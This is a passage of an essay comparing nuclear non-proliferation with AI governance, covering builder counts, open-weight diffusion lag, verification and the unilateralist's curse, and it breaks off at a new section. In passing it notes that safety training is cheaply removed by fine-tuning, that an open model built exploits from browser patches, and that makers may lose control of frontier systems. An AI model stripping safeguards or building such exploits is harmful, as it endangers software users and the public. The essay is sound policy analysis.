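# Nuclear Weapons and AI Compared: Counting the Builders, Judging the Danger and Stopping Reckless Projects

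## The comparison and the two technologies

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons, usually to ask whether the methods that slowed the spread of the bomb could also slow the spread of dangerous AI. Nuclear weapons are explosives that release the energy held in atomic nuclei, and nine countries have them (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). AI is software that does work that otherwise takes human intelligence. The comparison mostly concerns the most capable AI, the large general-purpose models that private companies train and sell. Since 1945 governments have created treaties, inspections and export rules against nuclear proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it before. AI is subject to export controls on chips and scattered national laws, but it has no international inspectorate.

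One line of reasoning holds that AI is the harder of the two to control. Set out in steps, it goes:

1. Few actors can get nuclear weapons, because nobody can build one without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to measure.
2. Governments know what a nuclear weapon does and do not dispute that it is dangerous.
3. Many actors can work on AI, and nobody has a firm count of them.
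4. Experts disagree about which AI projects are dangerous.
5. To stop a dangerous project, other people have to recognise it, find it and have some way to hold it back.
6. So dangerous AI projects are harder to identify, and harder to stop, than bomb programmes.

In this argument, a project is dangerous if it has a serious chance of causing catastrophic harm, either because people misuse the system or because its makers lose control of it.

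The claims about danger have good support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in Washington of more than 60 specialists in nuclear policy and AI. They considered the catastrophic risks of nuclear use certain and comparatively well understood, and the risks of AI uncertain, changeable and scattered across civilian and military life. Scientists were already divided over AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, contrasted the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak openly about AI's dangers, with the views of experts who saw little hard evidence of a threat to human survival and worried more about infrastructure failures. The industry was still divided in November 2026, when The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight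 of AI risks* (2026) listed executives linked to the leading model developers Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX among those urging a slowdown, while the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and of Meta, the owner of Facebook, wanted to continue at full speed. All these people have money at stake, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how large the danger is. But it does show that AI inspectors would start without the shared view of the danger that nuclear inspectors have.

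Only nine states have nuclear weapons partly because control worked, so it is awkward to cite that small number as the reason control was easy. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme that built the first bombs. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the project's scientists understood before their first test in July 1945 that the bomb had no essential secret. The physics was becoming common knowledge, and they had no particular reason to think that a determined state would fail to build a bomb.

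"Working on AI" covers both a student who adapts a downloaded model and a company that fills a data centre with chips. If both can produce something catastrophic, the argument is as strong as it looks, but if only the company can, few builders matter and the argument is considerably weaker. Which is closer to the truth depends on how people make each technology.

### Making a bomb and making a model

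A bomb programme begins with uranium ore. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. A state can make bomb material from it in two ways. The first is to enrich the uranium, which means raising the proportion of uranium-235. This is usually done by turning the uranium into a gas and passing it through long series of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Ordinary reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. The second way is to use the uranium in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, and then reprocess the spent fuel, extracting the plutonium chemically. Both methods produce fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon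 needs. The state must then design and build the weapon around this material and fit it to a missile or an aircraft.

The bottleneck in building a nuclear weapon is producing fissile material. Panda observes that only two isotopes, each of a different element, will work in a weapon's core, and that one of the elements does not occur in nature. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states can enrich or reprocess on an industrial scale, and that outsiders can fairly easily detect reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border. They also see a clear line between peaceful and military work, since a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching or reprocessing, but must do one or the other to make a bomb. The United States relies on that distinction in its agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich. Klyman and Piliero's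 claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose is overstated, since France reprocesses spent fuel on a large scale to make new reactor fuel. But a country that wants only electricity does not need to reprocess, so inspectors who find a hidden reprocessing plant have reason to ask what it is for.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Training one requires chips, data and algorithms. Thousands of specialised processors work together in data centres to supply the processing power, called compute. The data include text, computer code and images, and the algorithms are the model's design and the method for training it. The model starts as a very large set of numbers with more or less random values. The training program has it predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measures the error and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that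 would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous body of text for weeks or months. Further rounds train the model to follow instructions and to solve problems whose answers a person or a program can check. The final numbers, called weights, make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. At release, the developer can either keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, or make the model open-weight by publishing them for anyone to download.

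Compute is the scarce input for AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz trace the bottleneck to two companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute. Most actors also can't afford the investment required. Participants in the Washington roundtable put the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion.

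The two chains are alike up to the scarce step but differ after it, and the argument from numbers would be hard to defend if they didn't. Every bomb uses up its own fissile material, so a state that wants a second bomb must produce a second batch. A developer pays for training once, and after that the weights are a file. Someone who steals or downloads them skips the expensive part and needs only the far smaller amount of compute required to run the model. Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can prevent a model's spread once its developer has released it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safety training by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on data they choose. Few actors can therefore train a frontier model, but many can use and alter one that has been released or stolen. Each of these claims describes only part of the chain, and a good deal of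 confusion comes from applying one of them to the whole.

Nuclear weapons and AI also have different kinds of builders. Panda writes that states have held a monopoly on the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private firms develop, make and distribute compute around the world. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A treaty binds governments, so to reach AI developers a government has to pass the obligation on to companies within its borders, some of which know more about the technology than the officials who would supervise them.

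### The treaty and the agency

People who propose nuclear-style control of AI generally have two institutions in mind, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The NPT came into force in 1970 after, by McNamara's estimate, about 25 years of negotiation and preparation. Panda describes it as a bargain in three parts. States without nuclear weapons promise never to seek them and accept checks that their use of nuclear technology stays peaceful. In return, they get access to that technology, and the nuclear-armed states promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty defines nuclear-armed states as those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Of the other four countries with nuclear weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea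 announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA uses accounting, inspection and monitoring to detect in good time whether a state has diverted enough material to matter for a weapon.

Nuclear verification has a second branch, arms control verification, which AI writers tend to conflate with the IAEA's work. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), written with James McKeon, separates the two. The IAEA looks inside a state to confirm that a civilian programme is civilian. Arms control verification takes place between states that have agreed to limit weapons they openly possess. They negotiate its form, which has ranged from highly intrusive inspection under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles to remote sensors that detect nuclear tests. In AI, searching for a secret training run in a country that has promised not to hold one would be similar to the IAEA's work. Two governments that agree to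 cap their largest models and want to check each other's compliance need something closer to arms control verification, and success at one task would not guarantee success at the other. Panda and McKeon add that, in the nuclear record, political obstacles have hindered verification more than technical ones.

### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

Much of the enthusiasm for an AI agency like the IAEA comes from leaders of the AI industry and the United Nations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for an international agency on the same scale and a domestic one modelled on the commission that licenses American nuclear plants. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has pointed to the IAEA as a guide. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*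 (2026) reports that the idea was still being raised in the autumn of 2026, during the campaign for the UN's top post. But in the Russian news site Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, calls such an agency unlikely because the technology's spread is difficult to control.

Other people use the same history to argue for developing AI faster. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects examples from Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Anyone who compares AI to the bomb therefore has to say whether they mean the crash programme of 1942–45 or the decades of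 restraint that followed.

The fullest survey of scholarship comparing the two technologies is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University. Hatz searched academic databases and the web and kept 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. Some study the first years of the atomic age, and others deal with rivalry between states, international institutions or domestic safety regulation. The researchers know that the technologies differ and usually list the differences: AI is software, it develops faster, companies lead the work, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the risk. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can still be useful, because much of what these researchers take from it does not depend on the technologies being closely alike.

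Writers on AI take both concepts and warnings from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. They propose that rival states deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to disable the infrastructure it requires. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and one of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord draws a different warning from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He argues that since secrets leaked despite that level of security, an AI developer should not put off safety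 work in the hope that secrecy will keep its rivals well behind.

Third, they take licence to consider more ambitious ideas. The physicist Niels Bohr put international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt in person, and a 1946 American government report proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the industry. Neither proposal succeeded. But serious people considered them, and Hatz thinks this makes it easier to discuss, say, an international monopoly over the largest concentrations of compute without sounding irrational.

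Hatz's review left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendation, so the 43 it covers come largely from people who already thought the comparison worthwhile. It is a good guide to how they use the comparison, but not to whether the borrowed ideas would work. Most of the reviewed analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, including the agency's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly and is held by many people. One dissenter, Mauricio Baker, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

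Kahn and Horowitz want to drop the framework. They argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every sector, that it has no indispensable ingredient its holders can keep from everyone else (an "excludable input"), and that its strategic value comes in degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. They regard the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which fails if outsiders can get the goods elsewhere. They would instead rely on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and on the agencies that already regulate medicines, loans or weapons testing. They think that work on an IAEA for AI takes effort away from these alternatives.

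This objection is hard to answer if the aim is to control AI in general, but it has less force against a narrower aim. A government that wants to stop a handful of catastrophic projects can leave the bank's loan software to the bank regulator, and it may not need a regime that covers the whole technology. Kahn and Horowitz also allow one exception. A breakthrough to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so bring back the all-or-nothing quality of the bomb. They set this possibility aside as ambiguous and unproven. For someone looking for dangerous projects, that is a serious omission, because a project with that aim would be near the top of the list.

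Gibbons thinks the comparison is steering policy in Washington off course, and she discusses three matters she finds neglected: command and control, safety, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project. She concludes that the government needs room and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She still thinks the nuclear case is useful for showing the danger of leaving so much to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies decide, more or less alone, whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. Unlike a launch, a released model would cause harm through the many people who later use it maliciously.

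On release, she quotes a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who find "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capable and adaptable technology. This is the same break in the chain that appears once training ends. Panda and LaRoche still find part of the nuclear experience useful. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach about proliferation, non-use and verification, and argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Panda and McKeon single out verification as an area where the analogy, though troubled, still gives useful guidance.

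These writers largely agree on the facts. None of those who have studied the comparison in detail thinks that chips behave just like plutonium, but even the critics accept that chips are the closest thing AI has to it. They disagree about how useful imperfect control would be. Klyman and Piliero would put most of the effort into norms of responsible behaviour, because they think nobody can lock the technology down. McNamara thinks that governments could track chips somewhat as they track weapons-grade material, and that the most dangerous uses of AI could carry a stigma like the one the NPT attached to new nuclear states, though he expects easy copying to put that stigma under heavy strain. The usefulness of imperfect control may well vary from one part of the problem to another, which is a reason to examine each part separately.

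### The tasks in order

Identifying dangerous AI projects and stopping those who would build them for their own gain involves four tasks. The first is to count the actors who could build them, as intelligence services have long counted the states that could build a nuclear weapon. The second is to judge which projects are dangerous, a question that hardly arose with nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The third is to set a limit that no project may cross, in terms an outsider can check, and the fourth is to find undeclared projects. The order matters because inspectors cannot search for violations until someone has defined them.

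The next task after locating a project is to restrict its builders' access to chips, trained weights and know-how. If that fails or only slows them down, somebody has to dissuade them, and the way to do so depends on their motive. A mistaken actor goes ahead because it underestimates the risk, and better evidence may change its mind. A selfish actor knows that the project endangers others but goes ahead because the gain is its own, so only a change in what it stands to gain or lose will move it. The last task is to respond to an actor who has crossed the limit anyway. This must happen within the response window, which runs from the moment others detect a violation to the moment it succeeds. A state that diverts nuclear material still has to turn it into a weapon, which gives its neighbours time to respond, whereas someone who steals a finished model may need only as long as it takes to copy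 the file.

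## Counting who could build one

### Three nuclear counts

American intelligence analysts were counting future nuclear states by the 1950s. Three countries had the bomb, so the analysts asked which country would be next and called this the "fourth country" problem. France became the fourth when it tested a bomb in 1960. Analysts then began to speak of the "Nth country problem", because they expected more nuclear states and could not tell how many, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records. A full count has to cover states that have the weapon, states that started a programme and stopped, and states that could build the weapon but never tried.

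The first group is easy to count. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, list nine states with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. They are far surer of the number of states than the number of warheads, because governments hide the size of their arsenals and outsiders estimate it partly from how much fissile material they think each state has produced.

For the second group, *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) reviews the history country by country. Thirty-one states at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, seventeen launched one, and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. The tenth is South Africa, which dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Another summary of the same paper by Bleek gives sixteen programmes instead of seventeen, and scholars disagree about when interest becomes a programme.

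The third group depends on what "able to build one" means. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, call this ability nuclear latency and count a state as having it if it has had a plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Thirty-one countries qualified between 1939 and 2012. Bleek's total is also thirty-one, but this is a coincidence, since he counted states that considered a weapon. Ten of the countries with a plant went on to build weapons, and the other twenty-one never acquired one. At most seven of those twenty-one can be among Bleek's unfinished programmes, so at least fourteen had the means and never launched a programme.

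That minimum rests on a generous definition. Yugoslavia counts as latent because it had laboratory equipment that could make only small amounts of plutonium. Earlier estimates of the number of capable states ranged from 34 to 69, the highest being roughly the number of countries with any civil nuclear programme. One index based on general industrial and scientific indicators gave its top score in 2001 to Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, none of which could make fissile material. Five states without nuclear weapons met a much stricter test, the ability to make nuclear fuel on a large scale. So the nuclear count was never as firm as the familiar "nine" suggests. It became usable when researchers counted the plants that make fissile material, the scarce ingredient, instead of measuring general sophistication.

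Forecasters did worse than the people compiling datasets. Carl Robichaud, who has worked on nuclear security for two philanthropic foundations, collects their predictions in the magazine Asterisk. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that named eight states as candidates to get the bomb in the following decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Two of them had it by 1973, and two more got it later. After India's test in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten further countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa went on to do so.

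Analysts also underestimated how quickly a determined state could build a bomb. An American intelligence report in 1949 gave 1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. But analysts overestimated how many states would commit to building one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted building the bomb once it was physically able to. That was a fair summary of three cases and a poor guide to the next thirty, because most capable governments weighed the disadvantages and decided against it.

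The gap between ability and action is probably smaller for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a company that can train a powerful model can sell access to it, while a reactor owner gains little commercially from making a bomb. Still, more developers could build a catastrophic system than would, and nuclear forecasters went wrong by assuming that everyone who could build a bomb would do so.

### Knowledge as a barrier

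Officials in the early 1960s also wanted to know how much the secrecy around bomb design was worth. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, which asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair later left for a regular job at the laboratory. The participants could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them clues through facial expressions.

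In April 1967, after about three years of part-time work, they put their finished design through a hypothetical test. The laboratory judged it a workable weapon. One of the physicists later recalled being told it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The National Security Archive's documents leave out the technical details, which American law still keeps secret.

The experimenters were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. They built nothing, and according to their report the main expense would have been producing the plutonium, which would have needed a reactor, processing plants and several hundred staff. If design knowledge had been the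 main barrier, every country with a few excellent physicists would have been a candidate, but the need for fissile material kept the list short.

Frank also said in the briefings that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about the bomb, but that understanding was much harder to transfer, because so much of a designer's skill comes from practice among experienced colleagues. He was replying to a belief, common after the war, that the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Training a frontier model presumably takes the kind of skill Frank described, but someone who copies the weights can run the model without knowing how to train one.

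### Four layers of AI developers

A count of AI developers therefore needs layers, and four are enough for most purposes.

| Layer | Rough number in late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 to 5 | Good for public models, poor for secret ones |
| Followers able to train a near-frontier model | 5 to a few dozen | Moderate: several are known by name, the upper end is loose |
| Groups able to modify an open-weight model | Thousands at least | Low: an order-of-magnitude guess |
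| Individual researchers | Tens of thousands to over a million | Low: depends on who counts as a researcher |

The top layer is small on every measure. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google close behind. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantial providers of closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

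Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, may be a fifth member. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's October model at 55, above the models it listed from OpenAI and Google (both 53) and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Other measures put the same model two months behind the frontier when its weights came out. No index puts fifty members in the top layer, but whether it has three or five depends on which index one trusts.

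The concentration of hardware helps to keep the number of potential builders small. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. A newcomer to the frontier would therefore most likely appear in one of those two countries. The main gap in this count is undisclosed work, such as a government project or a company's unreleased model.

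*How far behind is open-source AI?* names DeepSeek, Kimi, Z.ai and MiniMax as followers releasing models close behind the frontier. Amazon joined them in December 2026 with a model called Ergo, bringing the count to five. The only upper limit comes from Klyman and Piliero, who remarked in 2024 that AI development spanned tens of firms and countries, but that includes a good deal of work well short of the frontier. The list of followers also changes quickly. Meta's Llama 3.1 was among the strongest open-weight models of 2024, and a list made then would look rather different from one made now.

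Nobody appears to count the third layer, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since a person who downloads a model and retrains it on a rented machine need not tell anybody. The same tracker lists 324 open models that such a person could work with. Each year, fewer people lack the necessary hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor match frontier performance within a year or less. The estimate of "thousands at least" is a guess from those facts, and the true number could be a hundred times larger.

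The capabilities of this layer are better documented. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A group with that budget could do the same without training any model.

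Individual researchers are the largest layer and probably the least informative. Most belong to a company or group already counted above, and the rest have little compute, so counting each as a separate builder would badly inflate the total. They matter mainly because they carry know-how from one employer to the next.

Many actors can work on AI below the frontier, but there are so few known frontier developers that a government could speak to all of them in an afternoon.

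### How far behind the followers are

These layers change over time, because followers can later do what only a frontier developer can do this year. This delay is called the diffusion lag. It is months for AI, but it was years for the bomb. The Soviet Union first tested one four years after the United States did, and France first tested one almost fifteen years after the United States.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in early November. Earlier open-weight models had similar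 lags at release: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other estimates differ somewhat. In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since the start of the year. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaked at nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the real difference in ability.

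For catastrophic risk, how far open-weight models lag in particular dangerous skills matters more than how far they lag in general ability. Hacking is the best measured of these skills. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran that summer, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

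AISI tested the open model GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks covering particular hacking skills, and it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The second result comes from fewer tests, and a model can stall on a long attack because it lacks either the hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. Even so, the lag seems to be greater on longer tasks, which is somewhat reassuring because serious attacks usually take many steps.

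All these figures measure how far followers are behind the models the public can use. Raschka says the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, the followers are further behind the frontier than the figures suggest. But outsiders don't benefit from the extra time unless the laboratories tell them what is coming.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Followers catch up partly because it gets cheaper to repeat what the leaders have done. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, which means it halves about every six months. On this trend, if training a model as good as the best of 2024 cost $100 million that year, it would cost about $25 million in 2025, $6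 million in 2026 and $100,000 in 2029.

Better algorithms account for much of the fall in cost. Kembery reports an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance on language tasks halves every 8.4 months (plausible range 5.3 to 13). This alone would cut the cost by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and cheaper hardware would have to account for the rest. Kembery allows that progress could hit a limit nobody has yet seen, and extrapolating such a steep trend over five years deserves suspicion.

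The price of using a model can fall faster still. For two pairs of models, AISI compared costs on tasks that both the closed model and its later open equivalent solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. In the other pair, the cost fell only from $15.17 to $6.12. These are advertised prices, which reflect commercial strategy as well as technical efficiency.

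Robert McNamara warned in a 1963 study that many more countries might go nuclear because the cost of a bomb could fall by a factor of two to five. If Kembery's figure is roughly right, the cost of AI falls by that much about every year. Any limit regulators set at a fixed amount of computing will cover less and less of what they meant it to cover.

### When one actor is enough

The number of builders matters most if a single one can cause the catastrophe. Suppose that n actors could each launch a dangerous project, and that each does so with probability p over some period. An actor holds back with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all n hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, and so at least one goes ahead with probability

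1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each actor has an independent 1 per cent chance of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is about 9 per cent with nine actors, 50 per cent with 69 and over 99 per cent with 500. For 500 actors to pose the same risk as nine, each would have to be about 55 times less likely to go ahead.

The nuclear record does not fit this formula well. About a third of the states that could make fissile material built weapons, so there was never any doubt that at least one would. The world survived because a tenth nuclear state made war more dangerous but was not in itself a catastrophe. The formula applies to AI projects only if a single project is enough to cause a catastrophe.

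It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to go ahead, which is certainly false. Suppose eight of the nine actors would never do it and the ninth has a 9 per cent chance. The total risk is still 9 per cent, but it all comes from one actor. A long list of builders is therefore less worrying if inspectors can tell which ones are reckless, because they can ignore the others.

Independence is the weaker assumption. AI developers read the same research, hire from the same pool, answer to similar investors and operate under a small number of governments, so their decisions are correlated. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the evidence of danger is clear and everyone holds back, and a 10 per cent chance that it misleads the whole field and each actor then goes ahead with probability 10 per cent. Each actor's overall probability is still 1 per cent. But the chance that at least one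 of 500 actors goes ahead is 10 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent if they decided independently. For nine actors, it is 6 per cent compared with 9. When actors share their mistakes, the number of actors matters much less, and most of the danger comes from the whole field being wrong at once.

Rivalry also links decisions. If one company's project persuades others that they must start their own, p rises for all of them at once. Something similar happened with the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his programme, because he understood that Truman would not give up the American one.

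Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that the problem arises even if every actor means well. In their model, each actor estimates, with some random error, whether a project would do more good than harm, and goes ahead if they think it would. If any one actor can launch the project alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. Because of this "unilateralist's curse", a group of careful people will go ahead with harmful projects more often than a typical member would.

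In the model, p depends on how large the project's harm is compared with the spread of the actors' errors in judging it. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve. If the harm is 2.3 times their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, each actor judges the project beneficial about 1 per cent of the time, the figure used above. If the harm is only one standard deviation, each actor gets it wrong 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of nine actors goes ahead is 79 per cent. The curse is worst for projects whose harm is real but hard to see, which describes many of the AI projects that experts argue about.

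The three philosophers recommend that an actor in this position consider the others' restraint instead of relying wholly on its own judgement. One way to do this is to vote. If the same nine actors go ahead only when a majority favours the project, the chance of a mistake falls from 79 per cent to under 1 per cent. But the actors have to know who the others are and be willing to follow the result. Five frontier developers could meet those conditions, but thousands of people with a downloaded model could not. A selfish actor would ignore the vote, because it isn't going ahead on the basis of a mistaken estimate.

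### Easy nukes, and two replies

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the extreme case. He imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion at home from common materials. Governments in 1945 would then have had no scarce ingredient to guard. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a country of fifty million would have fifty such people. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not survive the discovery of these "easy nukes" without far more intrusive policing than free societies have ever accepted. More broadly, he suggests that some technology of this kind may still be undiscovered, and that humanity has so far been lucky in what it has found.

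Kembery connects the bomb to AI using a remark by Emilio Segrè, a physicist who worked on the wartime bomb. Segrè observed that the whole effort would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. Bombs were hard to make because of nature, not policy. Current plans for governing AI rely on a similar fact, that dangerous models need enormous and visible amounts of computing. Kembery argues that small, hidden and open-weight models are making this less true.

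One reply is that AI capability, unlike an easy nuke, arrives gradually and strengthens defenders as well as attackers. AISI treats the diffusion lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. This was tested in the autumn of 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical software flaws that came to be called "Black October", and calls it the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also reports a huge effort to patch the internet, and takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

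That is a reasonable reading, though a strained system can also be about to fail. In the Firefox experiment, the attacks were derived from the fixes themselves, which points to a particular weakness in the defence. A defender who fixes a flaw in public now has to get the fix to users before a cheap model can work backwards from it to an attack, and a six-month lag between open and closed models does not help with that.

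The reply also depends on the kind of harm. A hacking tool loses much of its value once people have patched the flaws it exploits, so a follower six months behind may arrive too late to do much damage. Help with making a pathogen stays useful for longer, because nobody can remove the human body's vulnerability to disease in six months. A lag therefore gives real protection when the danger depends on the defences of the day. Otherwise it only postpones the problem, and attackers benefit as the price of a given capability falls.

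The other reply is that only a handful of firms build frontier models. A danger that no existing model poses will most likely appear first in one of their systems, when n is about five. If p is 1 per cent, the risk is then 5 per cent, lower than for the nine nuclear states. This is the best argument for concentrating on the top layer, and it is a good one for risks that come from building the most capable system, such as losing control of it.

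For misuse, the small number holds only for a while. If thirty followers have the same capability half a year later, the figure rises to about 30 per cent. Once a follower publishes its weights, n is in the thousands and the formula gives near certainty unless p is tiny. The nuclear count has stayed within a few states of nine for decades, but an AI count is meaningful only for a named capability on a given date. For a capability first seen at the frontier today, the small number stays accurate for perhaps three to ten months.

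## Judging how dangerous a project is

After listing the possible builders, someone has to decide which of their projects are dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can largely skip this step, because physicists have measured how much energy a splitting nucleus releases and engineers can calculate what an explosion of a given power will do. The distance at which the blast wrecks a house grows with roughly the cube root of that power, so a bomb eight times as powerful wrecks houses about twice as far away. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and survey teams recorded the damage in detail. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since.

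An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point stresses that the bomb's effects were sudden and visible, but says people may need some time to realise that a superintelligent AI exists.

### How certain the bomb was

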